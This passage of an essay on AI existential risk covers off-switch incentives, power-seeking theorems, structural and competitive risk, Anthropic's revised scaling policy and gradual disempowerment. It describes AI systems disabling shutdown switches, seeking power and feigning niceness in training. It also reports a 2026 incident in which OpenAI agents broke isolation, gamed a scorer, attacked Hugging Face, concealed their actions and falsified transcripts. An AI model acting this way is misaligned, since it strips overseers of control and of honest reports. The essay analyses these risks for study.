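- if it disables the switch, 100 − 1 = 99

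A system that picks the action with the higher expected earnings will disable the switch. The calculation includes no fear of death or dislike of the operators. Disabling the switch raises expected earnings as long as it uses up less than 10 units, the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing 50 days' earnings.

However, this result depends on the assumptions. Suppose the operators might notice the attempt immediately and turn the system off for good, leaving it with −1. If the chance of this is 9%, disabling the switch is worth exactly 90, the same as leaving it alone. At any higher chance, the system does better to leave it alone. The result also depends on how the system scores its work. If its goal is only to maximize its average earnings per day of operation, it gets 1 a day whether or not anyone switches it off, so it has no reason to spend anything on disabling the switch.

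Stuart Russell proposed a more general remedy in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* in 2016. He dismissed evil machine consciousness as "just silly" but thought that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch. He therefore wanted machines to have no purpose except to realise human values, to start out uncertain what those values are, and to learn about them from people's choices. Such a machine would treat a press of the switch as information about those values. In the example, suppose the operators press it only if the second half of the work would do harm worth −1 a day. Leaving the switch alone still yields 90, but disabling it now yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 1, or 79.

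This works only as long as the machine believes that people know better than it does when it should stop, and Russell admits that people are often irrational and inconsistent. Engineers would also have to give the machine this purpose, which Yudkowsky and Soares say no one can yet do reliably.

### From a preference to a takeover

A machine that disables one switch has not taken over anything. Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, specifies three properties that would make a system dangerous enough to worry about:

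- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

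AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is planning in this sense only if it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

Carlsmith's argument then runs through six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it.

| Carlsmith's premise | How it could fail |
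|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build systems with all three properties at a feasible cost | Progress stalls before systems outdo the best humans at anything that brings power |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Specialised tools with no plans of their own do most of the valuable work |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | Training instils acceptable goals, or tests expose the bad ones |
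| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | They want little power, or the attempt would cost them too much |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | People, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, contain it |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | The world that follows is still a good one |

Carlsmith put the first premise at about 65% and the whole argument at about 5%, which implies he gave the other five together a chance of roughly 8%. In 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He calls these estimates subjective and highly unstable. They are alarming for an event of this size, but far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

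Carlsmith, too, says this danger differs from an accident because the system resists correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. He thinks other kinds of AI failure are less likely to become existential because people can notice and correct them.

His argument doesn't require speed, since the damage could add up across many systems over years. A sudden takeover needs something more, such as one system getting so far ahead that nobody can check it. Bostrom considers an agent that gains a decisive advantage by becoming the first superintelligence, and says it would have especially strong reasons to improve itself.

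An obvious objection to the idea of a sudden takeover is that AI depends on people. Its data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs, and its chips come from a few factories with suppliers in many countries. A system that killed the people who run all this would soon stop working. Omohundro's own reasoning therefore implies that it would have a strong motive to keep them alive and at work.

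The objection is a good one against stories in which a system wipes out humanity overnight using today's infrastructure. But a system might take control without killing anyone, by paying, deceiving or threatening the people it needs. It might also wait until it no longer needed them. Bostrom warns that an agent could cooperate with people while that served its goal and turn on them once it didn't. The more physical work people had already handed to machines, the less the system would need people and the shorter its wait would be. Growing human dependence on AI would therefore make a sudden takeover easier.

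### How strong is the pull towards power?

The fourth premise needs more than the observation that power is useful, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something stronger in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well the agent could do, on average, across many reward functions.

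In a small example, an agent can go left, to a shutdown state it can never leave, or right, to a place from which it can settle permanently in any of three other states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so going left is best in those six and going right is best in the other 18. The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another final state makes staying on best.

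Turner and colleagues show that, in many environments, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, such an agent would tend to avoid the ghosts even under reward functions that are nothing like the game's usual score. This tendency comes from the structure of the environment, which answers the objection that only a human-like instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown.

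The result supports much weaker conclusions about real machines. "Most" counts every assignment of rewards equally, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated settings. They did not establish when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others. A Pac-Man player that stays alive, for example, keeps its options open without taking power from anyone. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimal behaviour and covered a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes. Their work does not show which goals real systems will have. Turner later decided that optimal policies had been the wrong thing to study.

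The philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would then be likely to do. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

Gallow gives an example in which the bias towards more choices makes a machine likely to risk its own survival. The machine can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it is likely to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion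 is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow also objects to inferring that it is rational to pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, because the attempt would require too many sacrifices and would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice little in such efforts. He answers that a sacrifice involves something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what the machine would sacrifice without knowing its desires. That seems only partly right. In the off-switch example, a system that got better at concealment might reduce the chance of detection from 20% to 1%, which would raise the value of disabling the switch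 from 79 to 98. This would change its decision whatever the units stood for.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a tendency to pursue power would not be enough for a takeover. Systems would have to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without always trying to destroy their rivals. So an AI system with some unintended goals might still give enough weight to human welfare to leave people in charge. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Philosophical Studies, 2025) challenges even the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. It argues that instrumental rationality does not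 require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it still has.

These objections defeat the claim that almost any goal would lead to takeover, but they don't show that actual systems have safe goals. Gallow himself says that only careful empirical work can settle what desires those systems are likely to have.

### Do language models have goals at all?

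Thorstad thinks language models give grounds for optimism. Older examples of misplaced goals came from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. A language model understands what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a model would do while trying to complete a task.

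A related objection is that people project stories about survival onto systems that merely continue text. A model is trained on a lot of fiction in which computers fight for their lives, so it may write that it wants to live because the conversation resembles one of those stories. This is a good reason to distrust a model's statements about its wishes, but the desperation experiment suggests that patterns learnt from human writing can also affect what a model does.

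In the 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says he sees no good evidence that future language models will threaten humanity's existence without being instructed to carry out a large-scale task. He does worry about people giving large projects to models they have turned into agents, by which he means systems that act over many steps towards some end. He also worries about competitive pressure to automate decisions across the economy. That concern is closer to the drift Kaczynski described than to a takeover.

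### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack.

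METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on the investigation. Agents given impossible exercises tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

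This is a clear case of harm without hostility, because the agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to a passing score. They also sought information, help from other agents and ways to hide what they had done, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

The incident also counts against Thorstad's optimism about language models. METR describes agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* records one that refused because it judged the activity malicious. The models could evidently tell that something was wrong, but most of those using the message board at the time went ahead. Each agent had a separate exercise, and together they turned these exercises into a large project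 of their own, without being given the large-scale task that Turner's post supposes.

The incident is much weaker evidence for takeover. METR identified the agents' motive as passing a test, which gave them no obvious use for lasting control over people. Activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. In Thorstad's terms, the agents pursued some power, but not to a catastrophic degree. They had started with instructions to break into software, so attacking another target was a smaller step for them than it would be for a system that handles invoices. They also didn't consistently act as though they wanted to survive. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own exercises to gain information for the group, often because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances.

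The investigation was also limited, because three people spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its finding about motive may not apply to them.

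According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the agents' misbehaviour, and to ask whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. The answer to the second question would be better evidence about the risk of takeover than the July attack is, because in July the agents only had to fool a scorer to achieve their aim.

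## How competition can cause harm that no one intends

People who write about AI policy would call the attack on Hugging Face an accident, because the agents behaved in a way OpenAI had not intended. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, they call it misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to only the last cause in what may be a long chain. They added a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations among people and organisations. One of their examples is the European railway network in 1914, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one view, which historians still dispute, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped a crisis grow into a general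 war.

One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask what would have happened if a single person or company had behaved better. Often the harm would not have occurred. But sometimes the risk would have stayed about the same, because someone else under the same pressure would have done the same thing.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. AI can also create this kind of pressure. If AI let one state track another's nuclear submarines, the second state might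 strike early in a crisis for fear of losing them, and the war that followed might not involve AI.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone helped write, later pointed out that structural risk has vague boundaries and overlaps with accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, commented under David Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That can mislead. In the Uber case, the engineers chose to turn off the brake, under pressure that their managers had partly created. It is better to look for incentives as one possible cause in any case of harm, alongside carelessness and bad intentions.

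### Why careful firms would give in

Suppose 100 firms employ people to review their AI systems' decisions. A firm that drops this review gains 5, but the extra errors cost each of the 100 firms, including itself, 0.1.

| Other firms that have dropped review | Result for a firm that keeps it | Result for a firm that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 49 | −4.9 | 0 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −5 |

A firm is 4.9 better off if it drops review, whatever the others have done. Once 50 firms have dropped it, they are back where they started, and the firms that kept it have each lost 5. Those firms still gain by dropping it too, but once all 100 have done so, each is 5 worse off than at the start. Every manager could work this out in advance and still drop review, so warning them about the danger would not be enough.

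This adds a motive to the one in Kaczynski's manifesto, where people hand decisions to machines because the results are better. These firms hand over decisions even though they know the results will be worse for everybody.

A law that fined firms for dropping review would remove the incentive to drop it if the fine were more than 4.9, or more than 9.8 if inspectors caught only half the offenders. Liability could also work. A firm that had to compensate the other 99 for the harm it did them would pay 9.9 and end up 5 worse off. But the victims would have to trace their losses to the firm that caused them, and if they recovered less than about half, dropping review would be profitable again. The firms could also agree on a shared standard. All of them would prefer that to losing 5 each, but any one of them would gain more by secretly breaking it. The others would therefore need a way to check,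 and a penalty such as refusing to trade with firms that fail the check.

Having fewer competitors would not necessarily help. If the 100 firms merged into ten equal groups, a group that dropped review at one of its firms would gain 5 and lose only 1 across its ten firms. A group would have to own more than half the market before it lost more than it gained by dropping review. Ten groups could monitor one another more easily than 100 firms could, though.

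The numbers are invented, and the result depends on most of the harm falling on others. If a firm lost 6 by dropping review, it would keep review even if no law required it. For example, a bank loses its own money when its software approves bad loans, so it has good reason to check the software.

### Getting what can be measured

The firms in the example can see the harm. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes how people might lose that ability. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Software can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder for software to learn this way how to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick test of success.

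People therefore give their systems proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. A police department might tell its software to lower the number of complaints. Preventing crime would reduce complaints, but so would making them harder to file or hiding evidence of police failures. The more strategies a system can try, the more likely it is to find these shortcuts.

Police forces have manipulated crime figures without AI, and people have found out and changed the measures. Christiano expects such corrections to keep working for a while. But as AI systems become more complex, he argues, people will need other AI systems to spot the problems and suggest better measures, and they will have to train those on something measurable too. Eventually people will no longer be able to correct the process. He doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone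 wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some states might slow down their use of AI, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

The harm depends largely on whether AI overseers would share the faults of the systems they oversee. An auditing program scored on finding hidden complaints has a different proxy from the police software, so it might catch much of what the police software hides. But people can reward the auditor only for discoveries they can confirm, so it may never learn to find the rest. Christiano's account is a forecast, and he offers no evidence about which effect would be stronger.

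The second half of Christiano's post is about systems that seek influence. They would do well in training because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and selecting systems that seem nice would favour those best at seeming nice. They might stay useful until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Bostrom's agent also cooperates with people only while it needs them, but Christiano describes many such systems, none of which has to be far ahead of the others. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on the machines.

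Carl Shulman commented that the post's wording misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. AI systems that had gained control of such armies could take what they wanted by force, so a slow loss of human influence could end in the kind of takeover that Bostrom and Carlsmith describe.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tells a story in which no single person or system is to blame. Companies buy software that advises managers, and it works so well that it replaces most of them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster than people can and trade increasingly with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without anything from outside. Critch calls this network the production web. Its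 companies replace their workers, giving them generous payouts, and switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail.

Customers get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies have done harm. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they already rely on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

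Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But the companies move to countries with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom. The stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Governments could then shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

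All the versions end the same way. Critch calls what they share a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to divert one member. Similarly, he thinks fixing or shutting down one company's AI might achieve less than changing the terms on which all the companies compete.

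Critch wrote the versions to have the same ending, so they illustrate what a robust process would be but don't show that the real economy contains one. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. His ending also requires more than competition, because he supposes that the companies' real objectives are products of training that nobody fully understands. A company that still served its owners would not want to use up the air they breathe, although it might add a little to the damage if it suffered only a fraction of the harm, as in the example of the 100 firms.

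Even if people survived, being rich but unable to stop the companies would already be close to what Kaczynski described. Kulveit and colleagues later argued that people could lose influence over governments and culture in a similar way.

### Small failures that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The decisive way is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by the paperclip machine. The accumulative way is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the accumulative way to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas does very little by itself.

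Her "perfect storm" scenario takes place in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. It unfolds roughly as follows:

1. Personalised propaganda and faked evidence make rational public debate almost impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Democratic as well as authoritarian governments keep their citizens under constant watch, so people censor themselves and trust their institutions less.
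4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Wealth is extremely concentrated, and automated trading makes markets less stable.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts bring down financial markets. People riot, and the propaganda of earlier years turns them against one another.
7. Faults in AI systems that had seemed minor get worse under the strain and spread to hospitals and communications.
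8. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Competition explains part of this, since firms automate faster than workers can find new jobs and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. But it does not explain the cyberattack, which is deliberate, so the scenario combines structural risk with misuse. People suffer here because the systems they depend on stop working, whereas in Critch's production web the systems work too well for anyone to stop them.

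Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse, and most economies were growing again by 2021. She allows for partial recoveries before the collapse, but the damage will accumulate only if it arrives faster than societies repair it, and we cannot tell from a scenario whether it would. Critics such as Jedlička doubt the hypothesis, and Kasirzadeh herself says it needs support from computer simulations and better monitoring.

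### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, dropped a safety pledge and cited competition as a reason. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, first published in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which implicitly required the company to pause training if its AI advanced faster than its safety procedures.

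Anthropic says in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "a collective action problem" drove the change. The overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

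Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that clear danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, thinks that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

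In the example of the 100 firms, a firm that keeps its review puts itself at a disadvantage but benefits everyone else a little. Anthropic goes further and claims that if it paused alone, everyone might be worse off. This could be true, but the claim also suits the company commercially and would be hard for outsiders to check.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. They think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved others to act, whereas a published report of high risk will not. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

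Some critics felt misled, because many people had taken the pledge to be binding. But an "escape clause" in a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They prefer an open admission to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also note that the company did not lower its existing protections and now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, although it still largely assesses its own work.

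Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. This second promise is like a firm's promise to keep its review as long as all the others keep theirs. It could help maintain a shared standard, but one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. Version 3.4 of the policy, issued in July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

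The episode is evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, even at the first company to publish such a policy, but it does not show that harm resulted, because Anthropic was responding to a situation it expected but had not yet faced. The policy had also encouraged safety commitments elsewhere. Since it was first published in September 2023, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and these informed rules in California, New York and the European Union.

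### Why not regulate AI like other industries?

Airlines could save money by cutting maintenance, and drug companies by cutting trials, but governments limit how much they can cut. On this view, the 100 firms have an ordinary problem with well-known remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe largely agree when the competition is within one country, where they think the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

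They expect more difficulty between countries, because no authority governs them all. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said his country would probably build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Two rival states could both say this sincerely and still build the weapons, if each came to believe that the other had started.

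States have sometimes solved such problems. They phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made refusing to join less profitable. Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and scientists could measure whether the ozone layer was recovering.

A similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce as long as tests cannot establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Developers also have no obvious substitute for more capable models. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. This makes careless firms easier to identify, but does not by itself remove the 4.9 that a firm gains from having a weak plan.

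Regulators would also have to act before firms and their customers became too dependent on the systems to give them up. They are most likely to do so when the harm is easy to see and trace, as after a plane crash. They would have much more trouble with the harm Christiano describes, because the figures they relied on would show fewer complaints and higher profits.

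## Gradual disempowerment and how it would work

Regulators will protect people from harmful competition only if governments go on wanting them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments want this partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to care how people fared. The paper makes similar arguments about companies and culture, and concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any person or machine seizing power.

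"Gradual Disempowerment" calls an institution aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Explicit alignment comes from what people do to steer the institution, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's reliance on human labour and thought. A mine owner who cares nothing for miners still has to pay them enough to live on, and a king who wants an army has to leave his subjects healthy enough to fight. People easily overlook implicit alignment because every society so far has had it.

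The argument makes six claims:

1. Large institutions such as economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so because people steer them deliberately and because they need human labour and thought.
3. If AI reduces that need, people will find it harder to steer them as well, and the results may drift away from what people want.
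4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions influence one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed and protect themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

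Christiano's point was about software that hides complaints, and the claim about rewards extends it to whole societies. None of the six requires an AI system to have a goal of its own, let alone consciousness or malice.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that institutions serve people better while they need people than they would otherwise. It doesn't depend on institutions serving people fairly well now, which plenty of people would dispute. If institutions are already failing people, the danger is greater. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a society whose public debate has already deteriorated might not notice the drift or manage to organise against it.

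A version of the argument appeared at a leading machine learning conference as the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers defend a view, so its acceptance does not mean that reviewers confirmed the forecast.

### The economy

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income, according to the figures Kulveit and colleagues use. The two overlap, because people spend most of what they earn. Firms pay people to make things, and people's purchases determine which things are worth making. People also influence firms as workers, because a company that needs human staff can do only what enough people are willing to do. Workers can turn down jobs they find shameful or report fraud.

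AI could replace workers, and then the managers who choose suppliers, investments and products. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could compete with people at nearly all tasks, including any new ones that displaced workers might turn to.

Wages could rise for a time during this process and then collapse, as they do in a model that Kulveit and colleagues include. Suppose a table takes ten hours of human work, one hour on each of ten tasks, so an hour of work yields a tenth of a table. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost. An hour of work now yields a whole table, and firms competing for workers could pay up to ten times as much. Once a machine can do the tenth task, no firm will pay a person more than the machine costs to run. Until then, rising wages would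 seem to show that the worries were mistaken. Wages follow this pattern only when the tasks depend on one another. If a machine can do an entire job alone, pay in that job can fall from the start.

A common objection is that firms need customers, so impoverishing everyone would hurt them. Drago and Laine (2025) reply in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that these customers don't have to be ordinary households, because firms can sell to one another, to governments and to the few people who own a great deal. A mining company, for example, can sell metal to a robot maker and buy robots from it.

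However, people can lose their wages without losing all their income, because they may own shares or have pensions invested in shares. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) leaves out this investment income. Its model defines human economic power as the fraction of all labour income that goes to people, counts the work of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can) as labour, and assumes that human wages decline exponentially as AGI does more. It concludes that human economic power will collapse, but that follows almost directly from the definition and the assumed decline. If every household owned an equal share of the machines, wages could go to zero and people would still decide what most of the economy produced. The argument therefore depends heavily on who owns the machines and whether governments protect that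 ownership.

### The state

Citizens steer governments by voting, suing, protesting and lobbying. Governments also depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff ministries, and follow orders as police and soldiers. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas an army of machines might have done so.

An example shows how the need for taxpayers could weaken. Suppose national income is 100 and the government taxes all of it at 30%. At first, workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. Later, AI does most of the work and workers earn only 10.

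| | Workers earn 60 | Workers earn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax on income from capital | 12 | 27 |
| Total revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Extra tax if wages rise by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The government is as rich as before, but it has much less to gain from its workers. Suppose a school programme would raise wages by a tenth and cost 1. When workers earn 60, the programme more than pays for itself. When they earn 10, it brings in less than a third of its cost, and a finance minister who looked only at the budget would cancel it. The minister would now give close attention to the owners of capital, who provide nine-tenths of the revenue and might threaten to move abroad.

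Most of the public argument about AI and taxes is instead about total revenue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, calculates in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% within a single year before US tax revenue dropped below its starting level. By the tenth year, the share would have to be down to about 21%, because economic growth makes up for much of the loss. ITIF considers such a fall close to implausible, since labour's share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

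That is reassuring about the government's ability to pay its bills. But on ITIF's assumptions, taxes on labour would supply only about a third of revenue in the tenth year, down from more than half at the start, while total revenue stayed the same. A government could therefore come to depend much less on its workers before anyone saw a budget shortfall. ITIF's historical evidence is more relevant, because it suggests that labour's share may never fall that far. But machines able to do nearly all work have never existed, so the past provides little evidence about what would happen if they did.

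Total tax revenue might also fall if tax rates stayed as they are, because most rich countries tax labour much more heavily than capital (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*). With a rate of 20% on capital in the example, revenue would drop from 26 to 21. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches one. They recommend mainly taxing consumption at first. If AI systems later absorbed a growing part of the economy's resources without producing anything for people to consume, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate for this tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

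Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that chooses taxes for people's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep doing this once it no longer needed people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, Duvenaud said that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that freedom and private property were also the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects that citizens living on a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to give them more.

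Pensioners are a difficult case for this theory. They earn few wages and serve in no army, but democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Explicit alignment can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners once worked, that their children still do, and that their votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect elections. If machines held those posts, whoever controlled the machines could ignore election results. This is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend more on the power to use force than on taxes. A democracy that automated its factories but kept human judges and soldiers would be in much less danger than the tax example suggests.

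### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, look for evidence in rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Rulers of these states can become rich without a productive population, so they have less reason to pay for schools or listen to taxpayers. Drago and Laine call the equivalent for AI the "intelligence curse". They expect companies and states that make their money from AI to stop investing in people.

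In their view, AI would be worse than oil in two respects. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, but AI could do those jobs too. AI also doesn't run out as oil eventually does, so rulers would have one less reason to develop the rest of the economy. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

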